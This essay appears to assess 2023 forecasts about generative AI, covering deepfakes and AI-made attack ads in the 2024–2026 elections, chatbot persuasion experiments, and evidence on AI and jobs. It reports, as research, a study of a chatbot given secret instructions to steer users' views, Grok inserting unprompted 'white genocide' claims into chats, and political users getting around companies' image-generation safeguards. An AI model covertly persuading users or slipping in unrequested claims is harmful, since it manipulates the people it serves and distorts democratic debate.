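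The creators gave practical reasons. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team "purposefully made it more cartoony" when they drew a candidate, because people who liked the message did not care whether the image was real. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, put visible watermarks on his work after the prime minister said India should ban deepfakes. Balram Vishwakarma, the founder of a marketing firm, said nobody would hire him again if they caught him doing something shady.

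Daepp and colleagues conclude that fear of the law and of a ruined reputation did more to restrain deceptive fakes than cost or distribution. They dispute the bottleneck argument. A campaign can get distribution by hiring influencers, paying content farms for posts or messaging voters on encrypted apps, and a technically skilled person can avoid a company's restrictions by running an open model privately. Interviewees have an obvious motive to describe themselves as careful and law-abiding, and the team interviewed no creators in Taiwan. But their explanation fits the wide spread of sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements in both places, which the cost argument does not easily explain, because the people behind those had no public reputation to protect.

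### What the counts could have missed

All these figures are minimum counts. The News Literacy Project, for example, said when it launched its collection in August 2024 that it catalogued claims people had already debunked. The Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, thought it almost certain that some foreign influence operations remained undiscovered.

There is some evidence on private messages, where sceptics of the low counts said the fakes would be, though it comes from a single study in India. That study, listed in the table, started from two million WhatsApp messages, and AI-made content was just as rare among the viral ones as on public platforms.

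Text is a much bigger problem. Fact-checkers used to recognise a coordinated campaign by its identical posts, but an Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that ChatGPT could now vary the wording enough to avoid suspicion. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting simplified to traditional Chinese characters had long exposed foreign operations, and AI helps the people running them avoid such mistakes. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, worried less about any particular lie than about floods of posts "crowding out" ordinary democratic discussion. The counts above would miss even a thousand reworded posts if each one only expressed an opinion.

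Meta and US intelligence agencies can see more than fact-checkers do, though they can report only on the operations that have been detected. Clegg wrote that the covert networks Meta detected had made only "incremental" gains in productivity and content from generative AI. According to Simon and Altay, US intelligence agencies said in September 2024 that AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

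The counts also leave out genuine material that people dismissed as fake. Trump falsely claimed that a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported his offensive comments on a pornographic forum, according to Tuquero. In Britain, a parliamentary candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, which convinced some people that he did not exist, and he received online abuse, Stockwell (2025) told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*. Careless talk about AI fakes had made the rumour easier to believe.

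### Did precautions hold back the flood?

Officials and companies took many steps to limit deceptive uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections, many of which required disclaimers on synthetic media close to a vote. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within weeks of the New Hampshire case. Dozens of technology companies signed an accord in February, pledging to keep deceptive AI content out of the year's elections. Meta made advertisers disclose some uses of AI in political ads, TikTok began labeling some AI-made content automatically, and OpenAI banned the use of its tools for political campaigns. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University who helped build a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that he thought these efforts had mattered.

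Companies did block many attempts. Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the main American politicians in the month before election day, according to Clegg. That figure probably overstates how much disinformation the refusals prevented, because some of the requests were probably jokes or repeats, and a person with a serious purpose could use another tool.

It is harder to find the other sign of successful prevention, which is greater damage where protection was weak. Schneier on Security calls OpenAI's enforcement of its political ban ineffective and says that people widely used the tools for politics anyway. PolitiFact found that Meta's own generator readily made images to fit the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Ohio. But operators who could get around the safeguards mostly kept using their old methods. Russian operators, for example, could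 easily have used AI for the fabricated videos they posted on X and Telegram, where Meta says there were fewer safeguards. For one of the best-known videos, they used an actress, who falsely claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run.

Precautions probably discouraged amateurs. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw fewer voice clones from the popular service ElevenLabs after it began charging a dollar a month. The fee was trivial, but paying it tied each user to a real name. The drop supports the idea that people feared exposure, and it suggests that a small obstacle did much to deter those who had something to lose. It doesn't explain why well-funded foreign operations held back.

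### Volume, reach and effect

Forecasts of a flood of AI-generated images, audio and video overestimated the volume. Etzioni expected a tsunami in the US election, but AI played a part in about one in sixteen of the falsehoods that the News Literacy Project collected. His forecast was unconditional, so it was wrong even if precautions reduced the amount. Nobody has a trustworthy count of AI-written text, so we can't judge whether LLMs flooded the campaigns with reworded posts.

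Reach is harder to judge, because a handful of fakes found very large audiences. Gilbert + Tobin describes data that the Turing Institute commissioned on how three prominent American deepfakes spread. The ten accounts that did most to spread a parody video of Harris all belonged to prominent, right-leaning people, and its spread peaked after Elon Musk shared it. Three news providers and a fact-checking organisation were among the ten accounts that did most to spread a fake image of a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump, and all four had reported it as fake. These cases support the sceptics' view that distribution matters more than production, but they also show that distribution is little obstacle to someone who already has millions of followers.

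Nobody measured how many voters saw an AI-made falsehood who would not otherwise have seen the same message in a fake made without AI. Without that number, the claim about reach can't be judged. The pet-eating story suggests the number was small, since Trump and his running mate had already spread the story before the AI images appeared.

The evidence on how AI disinformation affected voters is better, though indirect. Stockwell found no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024, and gave as one reason that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. In one survey, 48 per cent of Americans said that political deepfakes had influenced their choice, but people are poor judges of what influenced them. Experiments on ordinary campaigning are a more reliable guide to how much voters can be swayed. Simon and Altay cite an analysis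 of 40 field experiments that estimated the average persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in American general elections at zero. In another trial, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have shown up in turnout or in a gap between polls and results. This reasoning can rule out a shift of ten points, but not a shift of one point, which is well within the normal error of polls and enough to decide a close race. They acknowledge this, writing that the evidence excludes "strong, measurable effects" but not subtler ones. They had been sceptics since 2023 and so were assessing their own forecast, but people who had expected larger effects reached a similar view. At the end of 2024, every participant in the last call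 of one expert working group admitted they had expected generative AI to play a bigger role.

Warnings that AI would swing national elections were therefore overstated, though its effect on the result in Slovakia is still disputed. Marcus was right that outsiders would use AI in the American campaign. Russian, Chinese and Iranian networks all did, but there is no good evidence that they affected the outcome. The World Economic Forum said only what could happen, so its warning can't be judged right or wrong.

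The sceptics of AI misuse predicted modest effects, and as far as anyone could measure, they were right. Their explanation is less certain. They argued that lies were already easy to produce and that demand for them was already met. If so, better AI should change little in later elections either. Daepp and colleagues suggest instead that creators held back mainly because they feared the law and damage to their reputations. If that is right, the restraint applies to local consultants and influencers, but hardly at all to anonymous operators abroad.

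## Was the election warning wrong, or only early?

If fear of the law and of disgrace did much to hold back deceptive fakes in 2024, the restraint might not last, because campaigns could become less afraid as AI became ordinary. The 2025 and 2026 elections gave some evidence on this, but only those in 2025 fall before the scoring date, so the American midterms of November 2026 count as the later check.

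### Fakes in 2025

John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she turned down every request to debate him. In New York, former governor Andrew Cuomo posted a deepfake ad attacking his opponent in the race for mayor and soon deleted it. Experts called 2025 the "tip of the iceberg", according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

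Reid and Cuomo both lost. They had also acted under their own names, unlike the people behind the Slovak recording and the New Hampshire calls, so voters who watched Reid argue with a machine knew he had staged it. Cuomo's ad was online too briefly to be a good guide to how far such ads can spread.

Better evidence on audiences comes from Britain, though it is not about an election. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), by Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, examines 112 fact checks that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026, all on content that AI had made or altered, or might have. People saw these items tens of millions of times in total, an average of between 200,000 and 900,000 views each. Politics featured in 71 of the 112, most often in fake videos of prominent figures announcing policies that did not exist.

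That is close to what people warning about misuse had described in 2023. But the researchers judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause a specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. They thought the other 46 could do harm, but this was a judgement of potential rather than a measurement of actual harm. Full Fact was certain of AI involvement in only 33 cases and almost certain in 13 more.

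### Counting AI ads in the midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle. In 2026 its staff began keeping a list of AI ads. They found them by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watching for deepfakes and other AI visuals in the ads they were already tracking. They then totaled the spending on each ad using estimates from AdImpact, an ad-tracking firm. The list covers broadcast television, streaming and digital ads.

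The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first count of spending on AI ads in May and a second in September, in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*. Greenwood (2026) reported the October count in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. After the vote, Deck (2026) cited a figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

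| Date of count | AI-made or AI-enhanced ads | Spending | Ads with no AI label | Ads from Republican or allied sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% | 70% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 73% | 81% |
| After the vote | Not given | $187 million | Not given | 90% |

Some of this growth came from a more thorough search. In May the coders had just started examining the ads themselves, so they relied mostly on disclaimers and press reports. But most of the rise since 2024 must be real. Of the 33 ads on the May list, 20 had first appeared since the beginning of April, and total political advertising grew by only 8 per cent between the two cycles.

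The change in method also affects the column on labels. A search for disclaimers will find ads that have them, so the rising share of unlabelled ads doesn't prove that campaigns became more secretive. Many campaigns had no duty to label their ads. No federal law requires it, and Greenwood counted 30 states that demanded some kind of disclaimer. Franz and Ridout (2026), two of the Wesleyan project's three directors, blame this patchwork of state laws for the missing labels in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*.

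Political advertisers spent $12.06 billion on the 2025–26 elections, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). The $187 million spent on AI ads was about 1.6 per cent of that. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts the cycle's total at just over $7 billion by late October, and the project's mid-October figure for AI ads is about 2 per cent of that. In 2024 the share was less than 0.0005 per cent.

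All these figures are minimums, because viewers often can't tell that an ad used AI. Michael Franz said in May that his team caught the obvious deepfakes but missed less obvious uses. There are probably a great many of those, since 83 per cent of political professionals in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants said they used AI tools at least once a week, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. The list would be far longer if it included every ad with a script that a chatbot had polished, but few people in 2023 were warning about that use.

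AI ads would make up a quarter of all spending, the share used earlier to illustrate a flood, only if the project had missed about $15 for every dollar it found. It is unlikely to have missed that much spending on ads that fabricate an opponent's words, because the opponent has good reason to complain in public.

### Attack ads with a known sponsor

The Texas Senate race between the Democrat James Talarico and the Republican Ken Paxton produced some of the best-known AI-made ads. One Paxton ad showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue on God and gender, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. An ad by Citizens for Sanity, a conservative non-profit, showed an AI-generated Talarico in a dress, singing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". That ad drew millions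 of online views, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), though many of those views may have come from people outside Texas or from repeat viewers.

The New York Times found that Republican ads used AI to place opponents next to Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms*, 2026). An ad in the Maine governor's race showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

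Viewers could find out who had paid for these ads, even if most carried no AI label. The people who warned of a flood in 2023 had mainly worried about fakes from hidden or foreign sources, in such quantity that fact-checkers could not keep up. A list of 220 ads is tiny by that standard. The ads mattered because their sponsors had spent more than $600,000 per ad on average by mid-October, which bought them an audience. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that distribution is the hard part, since many of the fakes that travelled furthest in 2026 came from sponsors who could afford to promote them.

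Spending on AI ads rose more than 3,000-fold in one cycle, which weakens another of the sceptics' arguments, that a further fall in price would change little because people could always make such fakes cheaply without AI. Quality and speed probably matter more than price, since a saving of a few hundred dollars is trivial to a campaign about to spend half a million on airtime. Greenwood notes that the tools had become easier to use and more precise, and Republicans told Axios for *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials.

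Attitudes also changed, at least among Republicans. Travis Ridout, another of the Wesleyan directors, told Rogelberg that campaigns had been slow to use AI video because they worried about ethics and how their own supporters would react. He thinks Republicans moved first because their leaders had spoken warmly of AI. Axios reported that the White House set the tone with AI-generated posts mocking the president's critics. Sponsors ran videos of opponents saying things they never said, even though 95 per cent of likely voters called this unacceptable, according to a survey that Greenwood cites.

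All this is easier to reconcile with Daepp and colleagues' explanation of 2024, that the people who made political media held back because they feared for their reputations. That fear was real, but it depended on what a campaign's own side would tolerate, which changed in the United States within two years.

Nobody can tell from the results whether the AI ads worked. Republican sponsors accounted for 88 per cent of the AI spending in the October count, and Republicans outspent Democrats on advertising overall, by $5.51 billion to $5.11 billion (Greenwood, *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, 2026). Democrats still won both the House and the Senate (EconoTimes, *Democrats Take Both Chambers as Republicans Outspend Them on Ads*, 2026). That makes a very large effect unlikely, but President Trump's approval rating had been falling, and Republicans might have lost by more without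 the ads.

### Could chatbots talk voters round?

Narayanan and Kapoor had made one exception to their scepticism, for personalised conversation, and many researchers have since tested whether it changes people's political views. They usually pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, then compare these people's views with those of a group who talked about something else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in Science in 2025, and *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, appeared in Nature the same year.

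Hackenburg and colleagues found that long conversations packed with information moved political attitudes most, but noted that nobody knew whether people would sit through such conversations outside a study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI could out-persuade even experts when both had to argue in typed text.

Campaigns usually buy video ads, though, and rarely have experts type messages to voters one at a time. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds in an experiment with 5,267 people. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the ads were about equally persuasive. Later models may do better, but ads have the advantage of reaching people who never asked for them.

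The most informative test so far took place in the months before the midterms. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examined what would happen if the company behind a chatbot tried to steer its users. A clumsy example occurred in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, but a subtler attempt might go unnoticed.

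The team built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group kept the normal chatbot, while a second used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third group used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

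| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, treated as a vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

(A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so 0.034 is a very small shift.)

Conversations seldom gave the hidden version a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of the policy, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered the subject, although the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week and had chosen basic income partly because it connects to so many everyday topics.

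Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. If the hidden arguments had no effect on the 40 per cent who never saw one, the average shift among the rest would be 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so passing remarks evidently persuade far less than a sustained argument.

The 21-point shift is real, but it doesn't mean that a chatbot could move an election by 21 points. The researchers measured it right after the conversation, and they deliberately chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions. Voters in November have usually heard a great deal about the candidates and already favor a party. In a campaign, the other side also responds. The participants were also paid to talk to the chatbot, which removes the obstacle that Hackenburg and colleagues had identified.

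Some of the effect does last. In a separate test, the same team paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The chatbot that praised it shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations more, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101, about 60 per cent as large. Velez and colleagues also can't rule out a small effect from hidden persuasion that would matter in a close race. They estimate a 1-point shift, with an uncertainty range from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one.

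Few Americans used chatbots in ways that could influence their vote in 2026. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of adults in a Pew Research Center survey said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. It also describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that people asked chatbots factual questions about politics, such as the date of an election, much more often than they asked whom to support.

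Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, found that 92 to 95 per cent of chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were accurate, with worse results in Spanish. About one answer in every 12 to 20 was therefore wrong, enough to send some people to vote at the wrong place or on the wrong day. Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed this kind of harm from carelessness in 2023, but few people asked chatbots these questions, so its scale in 2026 was probably modest.

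### Hidden campaigns and false denials

Covert influence operations remain the hardest part of the forecast to check. AI companies can add to what Meta and the US intelligence agencies reported in 2024, because they can see what a propagandist asks a model to write, including reworded posts that fact-checkers cannot recognise. They publish reports on the misuse they detect, such as *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*.

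But a company sees only its own systems. An operator who runs a downloadable model on a private computer leaves no record with any of these companies, and a chatbot's maker can't easily tell how many people read a post on another company's platform. A short list of banned accounts is therefore no proof of safety. A long list is evidence that people tried, and perhaps that the company looked hard, but it doesn't show how many voters saw the results.

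The liar's dividend is a different problem because it doesn't require a fake, only a politician who dismisses real evidence as one. Trump's claim about the Harris crowd and Mark Robinson's response to CNN show that politicians will use this excuse. But it works only if some voters reject evidence they would otherwise have believed, and neither case shows how many did.

The midterm ads probably made the excuse more plausible. Talarico was right about the video when he said that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race", but a politician caught on a genuine recording could use the same words. Ridout worries that voters will be tempted to say, "I don't know what to believe anymore", and stop believing anything. That fear is reasonable, but general distrust is not the same as a liar's dividend, because a voter who doubts everything may also doubt the politician's denial.

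### Early, or worried about the wrong thing?

Etzioni's forecast of a tsunami was about the 2024 election, so events in 2026 can't make it correct. Warnings without a date can more reasonably be called early. At the end of 2025, American campaigns still rarely used AI to put words in an opponent's mouth, and the few cases were stunts or posts that were later deleted. A year later, such deepfakes were an established form of attack ad. Anyone who had warned only that campaigns would use deepfakes against their opponents was right, and by the rules set out earlier, that warning counts as "early".

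The delay also has a good explanation, since most campaigns did not dare to use the tools until they had been available for a couple of years. If Democrats lose their reluctance as Republicans did, spending on AI ads could rise steeply again. Another tenfold increase by 2028 would bring it to about 16 per cent of total spending, if the total stays at its 2026 level, and talk of a flood would no longer seem exaggerated.

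Yet most of the alarm in 2023 was about anonymous deception. Etzioni had imagined a fake of a candidate being rushed to hospital, which would work only if voters took it for news. The ad of Talarico singing in a dress is meant to make him look ridiculous and attach a position to him, and it can do both even if nobody believes he really sang. Someone preparing for anonymous fakes would have put money into detection software and rapid fact-checking. Those do little about an ad with a known sponsor and a large budget, where disclosure rules and defamation law are more useful.

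The evidence so far suggests that the election warning was early rather than wrong. Those who gave it were right that synthetic media would be widely used in politics, but they mostly misjudged who would use it and how. This conclusion is fairly safe for video but much less so for text, because large amounts of covert AI-generated text could have gone unnoticed.

Repeating the News Literacy Project's count for 2026, using the same method, could change this conclusion. If AI's share of viral falsehoods had risen from 6 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent, and much of the new material came from hidden sources, the original warning would have been early rather than wrong.

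The other is an experiment in which researchers could show some voters an AI attack ad and others a conventional ad making the same charge, then ask them a week later what the candidate had said and whom they planned to vote for. If many of those who saw the AI ad remembered the invented speech as real, the sponsor's name on the ad would have done little to protect them, and an open attack ad made with AI would differ from a deceptive fake much less than it seems to.

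## Did generative AI take people's jobs?

The forecasts about work had no natural deadline, unlike the election forecasts, which could be checked after polling day. The economists and executives whose numbers became famous in 2023 allowed four years, ten years or no fixed time at all. Some headlines left out these time frames, so the forecasters and the people who reported on them should be judged separately.

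### Four claims about work

The most quoted number came from Goldman Sachs, where Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated in March 2023 that generative AI could "expose the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs to automation". They started from a US government database that describes what people do in more than 900 occupations. They judged that AI could do 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, up to a middling level of difficulty. On that basis, they estimated that about two-thirds of American jobs were exposed to some degree and that AI could do about a quarter of all current work.

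The 300 million figure adds up fractions of jobs. If AI could do a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, those four count as one full-time job, even though all four people might keep theirs. The economists gave a much smaller figure for displacement, about 7 per cent of American workers. These were people in jobs where AI could do at least half the work, a cut-off the economists chose for illustration, and most of them were expected to find other jobs. The economists also spread the effects over ten years, starting only when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. They left all this out of the bank's main economic forecasts because they were too unsure of it.

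*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), whose title is a pun on "general-purpose technologies" such as the steam engine, was written by researchers at OpenAI, the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. It estimated that LLMs could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 per cent. It did not predict how soon this would happen.

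Ford (2023) reported in *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work* that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected to pause the company's hiring for roles that AI might take over. IBM had about 26,000 people in jobs that did not involve customers, and Krishna could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30 per cent of them over five years, according to City AM's *IBM could replace almost 8,000 jobs with AI*. The company then said it had no "blanket" hiring pause.

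The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* surveyed 803 large employers. Their answers implied that 83 million jobs would disappear by 2027 and 69 million new ones would appear, a net loss of 14 million, or 2 per cent of the jobs in the data. Those figures covered job changes from every cause, and the employers saw slow economic growth, shortages and inflation as the greatest threats to jobs. Half the companies expected AI to create jobs, and a quarter expected it to destroy them.

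That survey also gives a reason to be wary of employers' forecasts of automation. In 2020 companies expected machines to do 47 per cent of tasks by 2025. By 2023 the share had risen only one point, to 34 per cent, and companies had lowered their forecast to 42 per cent by 2027.

### How a job gets an exposure score

Two of the four claims were about exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues used a list of 19,265 tasks from the same American database. For each one, human raters or GPT-4 judged whether an LLM could at least halve the time that an average worker needed, without making the result worse. They chose between three labels:

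- E1: a chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time by itself.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not, but software built around an LLM could.
- E0: neither could.

Here is how the method would work for a translator with five tasks, which are invented for illustration:

| Task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a short contract | E1 | A chatbot can translate text |
| Edit a colleague's draft to fit a style guide | E1 | A chatbot can edit text to instructions |
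| Summarise a three-page report in another language | E1 | A chatbot can summarise and translate |
| Check terms against a client's archive | E2 | The LLM needs extra software to search the archive |
| Interpret for a patient at a hospital bedside | E0 | The task depends on people meeting face to face |

Counting only the E1 tasks gives this translator a score of 60 per cent (3 ÷ 5). The team's main measure counts each E2 task as a half, because somebody still has to invest in the software, and gives 70 per cent (3.5 ÷ 5). Counting E2 tasks in full gives an upper limit of 80 per cent (4 ÷ 5).

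Interpreters and translators scored 76.5 per cent on the first measure and 82.4 per cent on the second, among the highest scores the human raters gave any occupation. A list of 17 tasks would produce those scores if 13 were rated E1, two E2 and two E0.

A score of 70 per cent doesn't show how many translators will lose their jobs, if any, because it contains no information about demand for translation. Suppose each of the five tasks takes an hour, and a chatbot halves the time for the three E1 tasks. The translator then finishes five hours' work in three and a half, a saving of 30 per cent. If clients want no more translation than before, they need 30 per cent fewer translators. If lower prices lead them to order 43 per cent more, they need as many translators as before, and if they order more than that, employment grows.

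The labels are also rough. GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same one of the three labels only about 66 per cent of the time, and the human raters knew LLMs better than they knew most of the jobs. The human raters put 3 per cent of workers in jobs where an LLM alone could speed up more than half the tasks, but up to 49 per cent once they allowed for software that did not exist yet but that people might build around the LLM.

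### What the headlines did with the numbers

SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023) describes generative AI as "automating about 300 million jobs over the next decade". This counts fractions of jobs as whole jobs and starts the decade in 2023, whereas the economists started it once AI was widely adopted. SHRM, an American association for human-resources managers, recommended an article that was closer to the original and said AI could automate that many jobs "in some way".

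Journalists interpreted the Forum's survey in opposite ways. CNN's *New report reveals what will cause net loss of 14 million jobs* begins by citing a weakening economy and the spread of technologies such as AI, so readers can't tell how much of the loss is due to AI. FM magazine's *Could AI actually expand the global job market?* concluded from the report that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated by 2027. But the finding that half of companies expected growth and a quarter expected losses doesn't show how many jobs each would add or cut.

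| Claim | Deadline | Verdict on the author | Verdict on the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues: 300 million jobs exposed | Ten years from wide adoption | Cannot be scored yet | Misstates the claim, and its own deadline is 2033 |
| Eloundou and colleagues: 19% of workers with at least half their tasks exposed | None | Cannot be scored, because it forecasts no job losses | Any headline about job losses is the journalist's own forecast |
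| IBM: 30% of 26,000 roles replaced | May 2028 | Cannot be scored yet | Right number, but omits other automation |
| World Economic Forum: net loss of 14 million jobs | 2027 | Cannot be scored yet | Unsupported if it blames AI for the whole loss |

None of these authors predicted mass unemployment by 2025, but warnings of near-term mass job loss were common enough in 2023 to be worth testing.

### Employment in whole economies

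Denmark is a good place to look because its employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones and its government keeps monthly records of every job. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and customer support staff. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded to the second round. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

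The study used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in pay or hours among people who adopted chatbots and subtracts the change among similar people who did not. If pay rose by 5 per cent in both groups, the estimated effect is zero, whatever the adopters earned to begin with.

The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero in all 11 occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction. An earlier version of their paper had put the limit at 1 per cent, according to FlowingData (2025). Low use of chatbots doesn't explain the result. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, 93 per cent of workers had tried one at work and 28 per cent used one daily. Even daily users saw no change in pay or hours.

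Comparing workplaces gave the same result. Those that encouraged chatbots had not hired fewer people, let more go or cut their wage bills relative to the others. But this method only detects differences between adopters and non-adopters. If AI lowered demand for accountants everywhere, both groups would suffer and the estimate would still be zero.

A team at Yale University's Budget Lab measured how the mix of occupations in the United States changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as two of its members explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. If AI had been replacing clerks on a large scale, for example, clerks would have become a smaller share of the workforce. The mix changed slightly faster than in similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high,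 medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise.

The team says its method would detect large job losses but might miss small ones. The Danish averages have the same limitation. Both studies provide little evidence about small groups, but they are good evidence against mass job loss by the end of 2025, though the Danish records stop a year earlier.

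### Workers aged 22 to 25

Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes accepting the reassuring evidence but becoming "less certain that nothing was amiss" by 2026, because the job market for young people looked strange. The best-known evidence for that worry comes from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and tracked employment in each group by age.

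Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

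The study's last version before the scoring date, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported a relative decline of 16 per cent after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. The team has since switched to the simpler comparison without that adjustment. On this comparison, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and widened by four points in less than a year. The adjusted estimates turned out to be more sensitive to how the team cleaned the data, and their precision varied from sample to sample. The evidence that exposed young workers did worse than other young workers in the same firm is therefore weaker than the evidence for the headline number.

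The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer people. After 2022, young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did workers elsewhere. In customer support, for example, the drop in hiring hurt young people looking for work more than those who already had jobs.

The team also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its chatbot, Claude, to do, separating requests that hand a task over to Claude from those where a person works on it with Claude's help. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about ten percentage points less in an occupation one standard deviation higher on that measure, and the effect shrank with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaborative use.

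Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from experience. New graduates have plenty of textbook knowledge but little experience, which would explain why the gap depends on age. However, the researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

### A fall that the national total hides

The findings about young workers and about whole economies can both be true, and simple arithmetic shows why. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the payroll sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two more exposed groups in November 2022. Take 10,000 employees and, to be generous, let 1,000 of them be that young:

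| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026, had exposed jobs kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed jobs | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed jobs | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 9,620 | 9,620 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,600 | 10,720 |

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. Without the gap it would have grown by 7.2 per cent, if nobody else had lost work as a result. The missing 120 jobs are nearly a fifth of those that young people would have had in exposed occupations. But they reduce total growth by only 1.2 percentage points over three and a half years, or about 0.03 points a month, which ordinary ups and downs in hiring would easily hide.

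### Other explanations for the gap

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When the payroll team adjusted for interest-rate sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations stayed at about 18 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates had stopped rising. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, mainly in industries that make goods.

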